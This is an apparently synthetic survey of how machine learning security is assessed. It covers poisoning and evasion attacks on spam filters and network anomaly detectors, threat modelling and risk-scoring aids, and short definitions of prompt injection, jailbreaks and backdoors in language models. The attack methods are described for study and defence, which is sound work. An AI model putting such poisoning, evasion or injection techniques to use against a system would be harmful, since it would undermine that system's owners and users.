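# Assessing the security of machine learning systems: general methods and application-specific tests

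## What a security assessment of a learned system has to measure

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Mail filters, virus scanners and network monitors often work this way, and all of them face people who profit from their mistakes. A security assessment measures how badly such a system can fail when someone tries to make it fail, whereas an ordinary accuracy test measures how often it errs when nobody interferes. The study of attacks on learned systems, and of defences against them, is called adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2018), trace it to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before most neural network researchers took it up.

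### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is simple enough to follow by hand. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. It learns from a training set of emails that already carry the right label. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that researchers at Berkeley attacked in several studies, splits every email into tokens (roughly, words) and scores each word by counting. Leaving out a smoothing correction, and giving spam and legitimate mail equal weight, the score of a word w is

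score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

where s(w) is the share of the training spam that contains the word and h(w) is the share of the legitimate mail that contains it. If "meeting" occurs in 2% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail, its score is 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09, which counts as evidence that an email is legitimate. For a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of all its words as if they were independent of one another. It then compares the result with two thresholds to choose between spam, legitimate and "unsure", as Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

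Many other classifiers learn by optimisation. The designer chooses a family of candidate functions and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and the learning algorithm looks for the function f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f).

The sum runs over the training examples, each an input x with its correct label y. The term ρ(f) penalises complicated functions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Any filter can let a spam message reach the inbox (a false negative) or block a legitimate message (a false positive).

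### Why held-out accuracy does not measure security

Designers usually judge a classifier on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the collected data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part once. The average result predicts performance in use only if future data follow the same distribution as the collected data, so that the same kinds of email keep arriving in the same proportions. Statisticians call this stationarity. The optimisation above also depends on it, because it uses the loss on the training data to estimate the loss on future data. An attacker with some control over the training data or the future data can easily break this assumption, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, regard learning when it fails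 as the core of the problem.

Suppose cross-validation finds that a filter misses 2% of spam. A spammer whose message the filter blocks can reword it until one version gets through, then send that version to a million addresses. The filter will miss nearly every copy. The 2% was measured correctly, but on the kind of email the spammer has stopped sending. Another filter with the same 2% miss rate might withstand a hundred times as much rewording, and cross-validation would not measure that difference.

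Accuracy measured without an attack can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Biggio and Roli plot a hypothetical pair in which the classifier that is more accurate without an attack loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger, so a designer who expects attacks should prefer the other. Such a plot of performance against the attack budget is called a security evaluation curve. The attack budget is how much the attacker may change or use, such as the number of words altered, the share of the training data changed, the number of queries, or the computing time.

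Data also change without any attacker, as when people begin to write about new subjects. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) distinguish this drift from attacks in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. An evaluator studying drift checks whether a classifier recovers quickly after a change, while one assessing security looks for damaging changes before the system is deployed. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which gives an attacker a way to get data into the training set.

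### The kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by influence, security violation and specificity, and most later work has kept these three axes. Influence separates training-time attacks (poisoning), which alter the training data, from test-time attacks (evasion), which alter the inputs to a trained system. Older papers call these "causative" and "exploratory" attacks respectively, though "exploratory" also covers attackers who only probe a system for information. Among security violations, an integrity violation lets harmful input through, an availability violation makes the system unusable for legitimate purposes, and a privacy violation, which Huang and colleagues added to the scheme, extracts confidential information. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad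 class of them.

Spammers usually attack a filter's integrity at test time, by misspelling words that the filter associates with spam or padding the message with words common in legitimate mail. They could also attack its integrity at training time. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words. A filter that considers only which words occur gives them the same score, so training on the harmless version as legitimate mail makes it more likely to pass the advertisement. Huang and colleagues report measurements of a comparable attack on a detector of abnormal network traffic. When the attacker added enough junk traffic during training to raise the average load on the network's links by 10%, the share of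 later denial-of-service attacks that escaped detection rose from 3.67% to 28%.

The standard example of an attack on availability at training time is the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The attacker sends emails containing a huge vocabulary, the user or the mail system labels them as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats every word in them as more suspicious. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), showed that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

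A small attack is enough because of how the filter scores words. Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a rare word that occurs in two of the legitimate emails and no spam, which gives it a score of 0. After 100 attack emails, the word occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, or 1.96%, against 0.04% of the legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.98. The same attack raises the score of the common word "meeting" only from 0.09 to 0.16. Any single rare word seldom appears again, but most emails contain several, and the attack has raised the scores of them all. A user who keeps losing real mail may then switch the filter off, which lets the spam through.

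The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, while the focused attack targets one particular message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker fills the attack emails with words expected in that message so that the filter blocks it when it arrives. Test-time attacks on availability are rarer. In one that Barreno and colleagues describe, the spammer leaves the filter alone and forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, so that bounce messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. An attacker might also violate privacy by querying a filter trained on a company's correspondence and inferring from its responses whether a certain email was in the training set.

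These distinctions determine what an assessor counts. An integrity attack produces false negatives, while an availability attack produces mostly false positives. A targeted attack may succeed completely while changing the classification of only one email in ten thousand, too few to noticeably affect any average.

The scheme has also outlasted the systems it was designed for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps availability, integrity and privacy. For systems that generate text or images, it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner placed on the system. Two attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots, recur in the later literature. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads, such as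 a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" more broadly. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce output that its restrictions should prevent.

### What to assume about the attacker, and when

How much an attacker can achieve depends on how much the attacker knows. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need protection, because an army can replace a key far more easily than a whole system. In machine learning, this principle means that an assessor should not count on the attacker's ignorance. Barreno and colleagues accordingly treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge in 2006.

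The analogy is limited because a learned system has no obvious key. The training data come closest, but a spammer writes part of a spam filter's training data. Huang and colleagues also warn against overestimating what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the data and the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses, such as which words occur) can rebuild the classifier exactly, and an assessment that always assumes this much knowledge may be too pessimistic to guide a design.

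Assessors therefore state how much knowledge they assume the attacker has. An attacker has full knowledge of the model in a white-box attack and can only query it in a black-box attack. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, because anyone who knows what a classifier is for can guess a good deal about its features and data. The attacker's level of knowledge is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attack scenario combines a threat model applied to one system with the attack strategy that follows from it.

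Timing also matters. Defenders have mostly waited for attacks and then responded. In the case of spam, this meant that each new attack worked until somebody had studied it. Around 2005, when filters had become good at analyzing text, spammers moved their messages into attached images. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and defenders had to train new classifiers on visual features.

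The alternative is what-if analysis. Before deployment, the designer assumes a certain kind of attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage and decides whether it calls for a countermeasure. Biggio and colleagues claim only that attackers will then need more time, skill and money for each step of the arms race, so the system stays secure for longer with less supervision. The analysis cannot cover an attack that nobody thought of. For example, a designer in 2004 who tested only changes to the wording of emails would have missed image spam.

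### Three kinds of assessment

Researchers have carried out what-if analyses in very different ways. In an application-specific, or heuristic, assessment, they design a test for one application, classifier or attack, using what they know about that case. In their work on SpamBayes, for example, Huang and colleagues reasoned that attackers can hardly trick users into marking spam as legitimate, but that users may well mark a strange, scrambled message as spam. They therefore set aside integrity attacks that required spam to be labeled legitimate and built the dictionary attack. This reasoning made the test realistic, but it is no use for a network monitor that learns without labels.

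Attacks from such a test often become a static attack set, a fixed collection that others reuse on new systems. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is one that the assessor designs or tunes against the particular defence under test.

An analytical method starts from stated assumptions and mathematically derives the attacker's best strategy or a limit on the damage. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of at most ε. For a target of 1% error, that fraction is just under 1%. Some analytical methods yield a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated set can change a given result. Cryptographers can often prove their algorithms secure under certain conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable information-theoretic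 proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and most defences rest on experiment.

A general empirical framework is a procedure that evaluators can use across applications to turn a threat model into simulated attacks and measured results. The result may be a security evaluation curve or an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. Biggio and colleagues proposed such a framework in 2014 and tried it on spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

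They call their framework empirical, although it starts from an explicit threat model and applies to many systems. They reserve "analytical" for methods that reach their conclusions mathematically, for instance through game theory. The distinction matters because the two kinds of method provide different evidence. A mathematical derivation covers every attack its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried, but only for systems that meet the assumptions. Simulation can assess classifiers too complicated for any proof, but its results hold only for the attacks the assessor ran.

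## Why most assessments cover one application, one classifier or one attack

When Biggio and colleagues proposed their general framework in 2014, they reviewed how earlier researchers had tested classifiers under attack. Most had carried out a what-if analysis without calling it one. They chose one application, one classifier and one attack, and simulated the attack using rules specific to that application, so a designer working on a different system could not reuse the procedure. Some wanted to expose a weakness that nobody had noticed, and others to test a system against a known attack.

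Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) add in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that evaluators often have to start again in each new application and can hardly compare their results with earlier ones. Biggio and colleagues still call the insights from such studies "indispensable". Three studies from 2005 to 2008 show why both judgements are reasonable.

### Three studies of single systems

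In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words a spammer must add to blocked spam to get it delivered. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labeled and tested them on 10,000 later emails to other users. Both filters add up the weights of the words in an email and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. The naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, sets each word's weight separately, based on how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to best predict the labels. When the thresholds were set so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

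A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words help. Adding random dictionary words made emails look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages this way. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words much more common in ordinary text than in spam worked far better. With the best list of these, the same result took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

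A spammer who can send test messages does even better. The spammer changes a message one word at a time until the filter's classification changes, which yields an email that the filter only just classifies as spam. Any word that makes this email pass must be a good word. With 3,000 to 4,300 queries, this method found lists from which 59 words were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. A longer search that also ranked the words by strength took more than 60,000 queries and reduced the numbers to 29 and 9. Maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, was therefore easier to fool than naive Bayes for a spammer who could query it, but somewhat harder for one who could only guess.

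Lowd and Meek also retrained both filters on examples of the attack, and the filters then blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the spammer in that experiment kept using the same word lists, and the result depends on the defender retraining faster than spammers find new words.

In their study of SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues altered the training data instead. They added 101 attack emails, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack emails built from a standard English dictionary did less damage, although they contained more words, because the dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings of real mail. The Usenet attack adds few messages, but they are so long that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset.

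For the focused attack, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack emails for each. An attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The researchers also tried a defence that discards a training email if learning from it causes many new errors on a small validation sample. In a preliminary test, this defence caught every dictionary attack email and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack, which targets a future email that may not resemble any in the sample.

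*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) studies PAYL, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet deviates from it. For each packet length, PAYL records the average frequency of every byte value and how much that frequency varies. It scores a new packet by adding up its deviations from these averages, giving more weight to bytes whose frequency is usually stable. Attack code stands out because normal web requests consist mostly of printable characters.

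To blend in, the attacker watches some normal traffic and estimates PAYL's profile from it. The attacker then replaces each byte of the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, and adds a short program that reverses the substitution on arrival. Finally, the attacker pads the packet until its byte frequencies match the profile. Padding can only dilute an overrepresented byte, so if the most overrepresented byte has a share f̂ of the substituted code and a share f of normal traffic, the padded code must be f̂/f times the original length to match exactly. The attack code in the experiment had 558 bytes. If its most overrepresented byte made up 10% of the code and 4% of normal traffic, the padded code would need 558 × 2.5 = 1,395 bytes, which still fits in one large packet.

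The researchers trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their own department and let the attacker learn from traffic on a fifteenth day. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets to learn from, depending on the packet length and the version of PAYL. The researchers also tested CLET, a public tool that pads attacks to imitate normal traffic. In packets of 1,460 bytes, every CLET attack scored at least 355, so a threshold at that level caught them all. A blended attack spread over three packets of that size stayed below 74.5, a threshold so strict that PAYL would have flagged 10% of normal packets. Packets of 418 bytes leave less room for padding, so the attacker had to spread the attack over 17 of them. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes was only slightly harder to evade.

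### Why researchers work case by case

An attack is worth simulating only if the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. Spam with a hundred extra words can still advertise a product, but attack code with a hundred random changes would probably not run. Fogla and colleagues therefore had to fit the decoding program into the packet and allow for its bytes when they matched the frequencies. Even with the general framework of 2014, the evaluator has to specify such constraints for each application.

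It can be hard to tell whether an altered input still works. *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), the report of a 2022 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Nedim Šrndić on this problem in malware detection. Nobody can reliably deduce from a program's file everything it will do, and a malicious program may behave harmlessly in a test environment. Šrndić considers the gap between the data and the real-world effect much smaller for images.

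The attacker's access also differs between fields. At the same seminar, Pavel Laskov described attacks on learned components of 5G mobile networks. An attacker there fully controls some phones but never sees a model's predictions, only changes in the radio signals that the phones receive. The usual black-box threat model does not fit here, so Laskov and his co-authors wrote a new one and tested it on six uses of machine learning in such networks.

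Another cause is that errors matter more in some applications than in others. Lowd and Meek could accept a filter that blocked 10% of legitimate mail, partly because some of the apparent errors were messages that users had mislabelled. The department that Fogla and colleagues monitored received about 311,000 packets with content a day. A false-positive rate of 10% would have produced about 31,000 false alarms daily, and even 0.01% would have produced about 31. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives no general guidelines on performance measures because the right choice depends so much on the application.

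Choosing data also requires knowledge of the application. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. It found 96.4% of the malware. When the malware came from Google Play too, Drebin found 84.6%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first test, the web address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. An evaluator who didn't know how Android apps are distributed could easily have missed this.

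Incentives push researchers the same way. At the 2022 seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor said the pressure to publish leads researchers to put the number of papers ahead of their quality. One working group described the drawbacks of testing live commercial systems. Testing without permission can bring legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. Once the owner has fixed the weakness, other researchers can no longer reproduce the attack or try to improve on it, so they seldom cite the paper. Attacks on public datasets avoid these problems. The group offered this explanation as a conjecture, and its only figures were the low citation counts of four papers.

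Papers also get past reviewers more easily when they use a benchmark, a dataset that many papers share as a standard test. Giovanni Apruzzese told the seminar that leading security conferences had rejected his paper on 5G networks four times. Each time, reviewers complained of missing details about the unfamiliar datasets, although those details were in the appendix. He said that published papers using well-known benchmarks often include very little about how the data were collected. This is one researcher's account of his own rejections, but the working group also found that research was concentrated in a few areas, such as computer vision, with little in areas that may attract attackers more, such as finance.

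Shared data can have serious flaws. Researchers tested Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, on a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network. Arp and colleagues later found that all harmless traffic in the recording seemed to stop when the attack began, so a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whereas Kitsune caught 88.2%. A high score on this recording is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a less conspicuous attack.

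Arp and colleagues looked for ten such pitfalls in 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, all from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 27 papers at least in part, and 22 used information in training that would not be available in practice. Three other pitfalls each affected more than half of the papers: testing only in the laboratory, using unsuitable performance measures, and having an inadequate threat model, which means not properly considering attacks on the learned system itself. A careful test of one attack on one filter was already an improvement on this practice. The 30 papers were not a random sample, but Arp and colleagues also surveyed their authors, and 92% of the 49 who responded agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is frequent in the field.

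### What case-by-case testing gains and loses

Knowing the specific case lets researchers keep a simulated attacker realistic. Nelson and colleagues assumed that users would label every attack email as spam, and they let their attacker write the body of an email but not choose its headers. A less restricted attacker might have done more harm, but the result would have been less convincing to someone who runs a mail server.

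Such knowledge also helps evaluators find weaknesses they would have no reason to look for if they knew only the type of classifier. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes one in POPFile, another naive Bayes spam filter. POPFile counts every occurrence of a word, including repetitions within a message, whereas SpamBayes counts how many messages contain it. The article shows how a spammer can use this difference to get spam delivered.

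Case studies can also lead to general methods. After the attack on PAYL, Fogla and Lee went on to reason formally about evasion in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*. The 2014 framework likewise lets evaluators use attacks devised for particular applications.

The findings themselves seldom transfer, however. The POPFile weakness does not exist in SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work on other filters with similar learning algorithms, but they warned that the effect might vary and did not measure it. One of those filters, SpamAssassin, uses learning as only one of several components.

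No one can rank the three systems by security from the published results either, because each study measured a different kind of damage under a different attack budget.

| Study | System | Attack budget | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | Two spam filters | 9 to 149 added words, 0 to 69,000 queries | Half of blocked spam gets through |
| Nelson and colleagues | SpamBayes | 1% of training messages | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
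| Fogla and colleagues | PAYL | Three packets of 1,460 bytes | Attack passes undetected, even with 10% false alarms |

Another working group at the 2022 seminar looked for a common measure of the effort an attack takes. It concluded that no measure suits every case, but that the average or median number of queries would be useful in most. Counting queries would not help here, because the poisoning attack and the blending attack need none, and neither does a spammer who guesses good words. The group also noted that the right statistic depends on the attacker's goal. The average or median suits an attacker who must get one particular film past a copyright filter, while the minimum suits one who can succeed with any of many images.

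A failed attack is particularly hard to interpret because the attack may have been weak rather than the classifier secure. If Lowd and Meek had tried only random words, both filters would have looked immune, but 112 better-chosen words defeated one and 149 defeated the other. If Fogla and colleagues had tested PAYL only against CLET, a tool made to evade detectors of its kind, they would have found that it detected every attack. Cinà and Pintor describe the same problem in later work on neural networks, where many defences seemed robust only because the attacks used to test them had failed for other reasons.

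### How far the pattern persists

Researchers had asked for more general methods before the 2014 diagnosis. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), which came out of an earlier Dagstuhl workshop, noted that little work offered provable guarantees and called for new formal approaches. The organisers of the 2022 seminar still knew of no comprehensive theory or design methodology for the security of machine learning.

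General-purpose software toolkits have made attacks easier to reuse by running many known attacks against a model. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) review these toolkits in *FRAME*, a proposal for scoring the risks of attacks on machine learning systems. They object that the toolkits measure technical robustness and ignore whether a real attacker could carry out the attack on the deployed system. They find that the assessments that do consider deployment cover few attacks and single domains, such as mobile radio networks or internet-connected devices. They have an interest in finding a gap that their framework fills, but their description closely matches the one from 2014.

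The advice has not changed much either. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still tells researchers to read the list of pitfalls by Arp and colleagues before they design an experiment. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new list of nine pitfalls for language models and checked 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at leading security and software engineering conferences. Every paper had at least one of these pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

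One of the nine is to test one model and draw conclusions about others. Evertz and colleagues found this in more than a fifth of the papers. They warn against assuming, without an experiment, that findings from one model size or family hold for another. In their own tests, resistance to jailbreaks differed between versions of a model released under the same name, and changed with the numerical precision at which the model was stored.

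## Choosing the attacks to assess and describing the attacker

An assessment by a general method starts with two steps that need no computation. The assessor first maps the system and selects the attacks worth testing, then describes each attacker precisely enough for someone else to simulate the same attack. Later steps cannot correct mistakes made in these two. If the assessor picks an attack nobody could carry out, or misses an easy one, even a perfect simulation will reveal little about the system's security.

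### Mapping the system

Researchers usually attack a model on its own, but most models in use are part of a larger system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of network monitors that first compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks, so some traffic never reaches a model. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each combining learned and ordinary rules. The outer layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as floods of test messages, and few messages reach the bottom layer, where neural networks are most useful. A spammer has to get past every layer and may learn the outcome only after a long delay, or never.

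The map should also cover the system's whole life, from data collection to retraining. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) argues that anyone who supplies data, a model or software may be able to tamper with it, and so counts as a possible attacker. Some attacks span several phases. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the attacker plants a pattern during development and later shows it to the finished system to trigger a chosen output.

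Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), present such a map for a healthcare system. Sensors send a patient's readings through a phone to a medical institution, where a model supports the staff. The map is a data flow diagram with two outside parties, ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Jaal and Bahsi draw a security boundary wherever an attacker could gain access. They check each element that exchanges data across a boundary against STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

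Small choices in drawing the system diagram affect which attacks the assessor finds. Some earlier studies drew the deployed model as an outside party, for which STRIDE lists only spoofing and repudiation. An analyst following such a diagram would not consider whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi therefore draw the place where the institution keeps its trained models as a data store, like a database. They skip elements that communicate only within one boundary, because they treat these as trusted. That saves work, but an assessor who shares Kawamoto and colleagues' concern about insiders also has to draw boundaries inside the organisation.

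A map of this kind also shows where an attacker could use an ordinary break-in to prepare an attack on the model. For example, someone who wants to copy a model by querying it thousands of times may first have to bypass the query limit.

### Selecting the attacks

The map usually shows more possible attacks than anyone can simulate. Several published aids help assessors choose among them. These aids differ in what the assessor must supply and in whether and how they rank attacks.

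*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance, consists of questions for a design review and a list of attack types. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the model learns from data that users supply, and how they would notice tampering. Most attack types on the list have a fixed severity. Targeted poisoning is rated "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "important", even for a model trained once on data that no outsider can reach. An exception is the reconstruction of training data, whose rating depends on how sensitive the data are. The severities come from expert judgement, and Marshall and colleagues do not test whether the list helps reviewers choose which attacks to assess.

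Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, criticised these documents in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), mainly because they contain no diagram of the system under attack. A companion document describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that the model reports a healthy patient as ill, and states that this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the clinic's image store, which does take special privileges. He also worried that the review questions would encourage teams to leave the review until a project was nearly finished. He suggested rewording the questions in the future tense ("how will you know?") so that teams ask them while they can still change the design.

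The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, started its 2020 risk analysis from a diagram. The analysis divides a generic learning system into nine components and lists 78 risks to them, with a top ten and a further ten risks to the system as a whole. Shostack welcomed the analysis in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, but found the list hard to use. Some risks overlap, such as "data confidentiality" and "storage", and the list mixes things attackers do with consequences, such as legal trouble. He concluded that it was more an analysis than a tool for making one. An assessor can use it to check for omissions, but still has to decide which of the 78 risks apply to the system being assessed.

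ATLAS, a public database from MITRE, Microsoft and others, records the tactics and techniques used at each stage of an attack, beginning with preparations such as reading the victim's research papers and obtaining attack software. This makes it a good source of realistic attack sequences, but it will not include attacks that nobody has reported. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 incidents from ATLAS with 12 from another incident database and 55 threats from research papers. It found several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of models behind commercial language-model services. A language model extracted the threats from the papers, so the list may contain errors.

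Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) try to quantify the choice of attacks in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They asked eight experts to compare attributes of attacks in pairs, for instance which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to obtain. They used the answers to calculate weights, and the weights to calculate a severity score for each attack technique. The experts largely agreed, with an agreement score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions ranked among the most severe techniques because it requires so little of the attacker. Poisoning scored low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

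Marshall and colleagues, by contrast, had called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because no standard defences existed and many models learned from public data. The two judgements conflict as general claims, but each can be right for particular systems. Anyone who sends mail to a spam filter that learns from incoming messages can influence its training data, whereas outsiders may have no way to alter the data of a model trained on a company's own measurements.

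Bitton and colleagues account for the particular system with an attack graph, which links facts about a network to what an attacker could do next. If a step requires several conditions, they multiply the conditions' probabilities. If either of two routes with probabilities p and q is enough, the combined probability is p + q − pq. Risk is the probability that the attacker reaches the goal times the impact.

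In their invented example, an attacker can query a prediction service and search for an input that it misclassifies. This attack has a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so its risk is 0.2. The attacker could instead break into the web server (probability 0.71), use it to break into the database of training data (0.61) and poison the model (0.35). This path has an impact of 0.66, so its risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or 0.1. The company should therefore deal with the queries first, although poisoning would do more harm.

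The calculation is easy to follow but fragile. The paper's general formula gives an attack with low performance a probability of 0.71, whereas the example uses 0.35. The lower value is more plausible, since a weak attack should succeed less often. With 0.71, however, the two paths would tie at about 0.2. The probabilities are also converted from verbal grades such as "medium", not derived from how often such attacks succeed.

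FRAME, the scoring method that Shapira and colleagues proposed in 2025, requires less of its user. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it, with one particular attacker in mind. FRAME multiplies the scores for the conditions an attack requires, so three conditions scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give a feasibility of 0.2. It then rescales feasibility across the attacks on its list, multiplies it by the impact and by a success rate taken from published experiments, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. For a system that ranks product reviews in an online shop, the top risk, with a score of 5.98, was a fake customer who submits variants of a review and watches which ones rise. Training the model on examples of such attacks would lower the score to 1.80, because similar attacks in the literature succeeded only 30% of the time after such training.

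Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, and three experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. This is weak evidence because the experts had already seen FRAME's ranking when they judged it, and the system owners who confirmed the ranking had filled in the questionnaires themselves. It would have been stricter to ask the experts for their own ranking first. The experts also noticed that the questionnaire had no question about how many queries an attacker could make.

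The printed formula for impact appears to contain an error. It multiplies (1 − severity) over all the kinds of harm, so worse harm lowers the score. For example, harms with severities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. According to the accompanying text, worse harm should raise the score. Subtracting the product from 1 would fix this, giving 0.95 in the example.

The success rates are also a concern because a language model collected them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. The published rates may also be too high. Researchers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for black-box attacks on image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks work less well on commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments.

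None of these aids has been checked against a record of which attacks later occurred. Assessors can use the scores to document why they chose one attack over another, but should not read them as probabilities. A sensible approach is to collect candidate attacks from the lists, remove those whose preconditions are not met on the map, and rank the rest by rough likelihood and harm.

### What real attackers do

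Attackers often choose among feasible attacks by cost. Much research simulates an attacker who computes gradients, calculating from the model's internals how each small change to an input would change the output. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that real attackers do this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

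They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The number of queries alone is thus a poor measure of the resources an attack requires, because it leaves out working time. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

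Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. Their phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Incident reports also miss attacks that victims don't notice. Even so, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, still cites them for the absence of any concrete case of attackers computing gradients.

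Assessors may have reason to use gradients even if attackers never do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, gradients let an assessor quickly find what such an attacker would find by trial and error. The study assumes this similarity without testing it, and the attacker would need many chances to try.

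*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what access outsiders have to their systems. Of these, 32.8% said outsiders could submit inputs to their model and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave outsiders no access to anything. Only 4.1% reported the access that a white-box evasion attack requires, but 34.6% reported enough access for an evasion attack that does not require inspecting the model.

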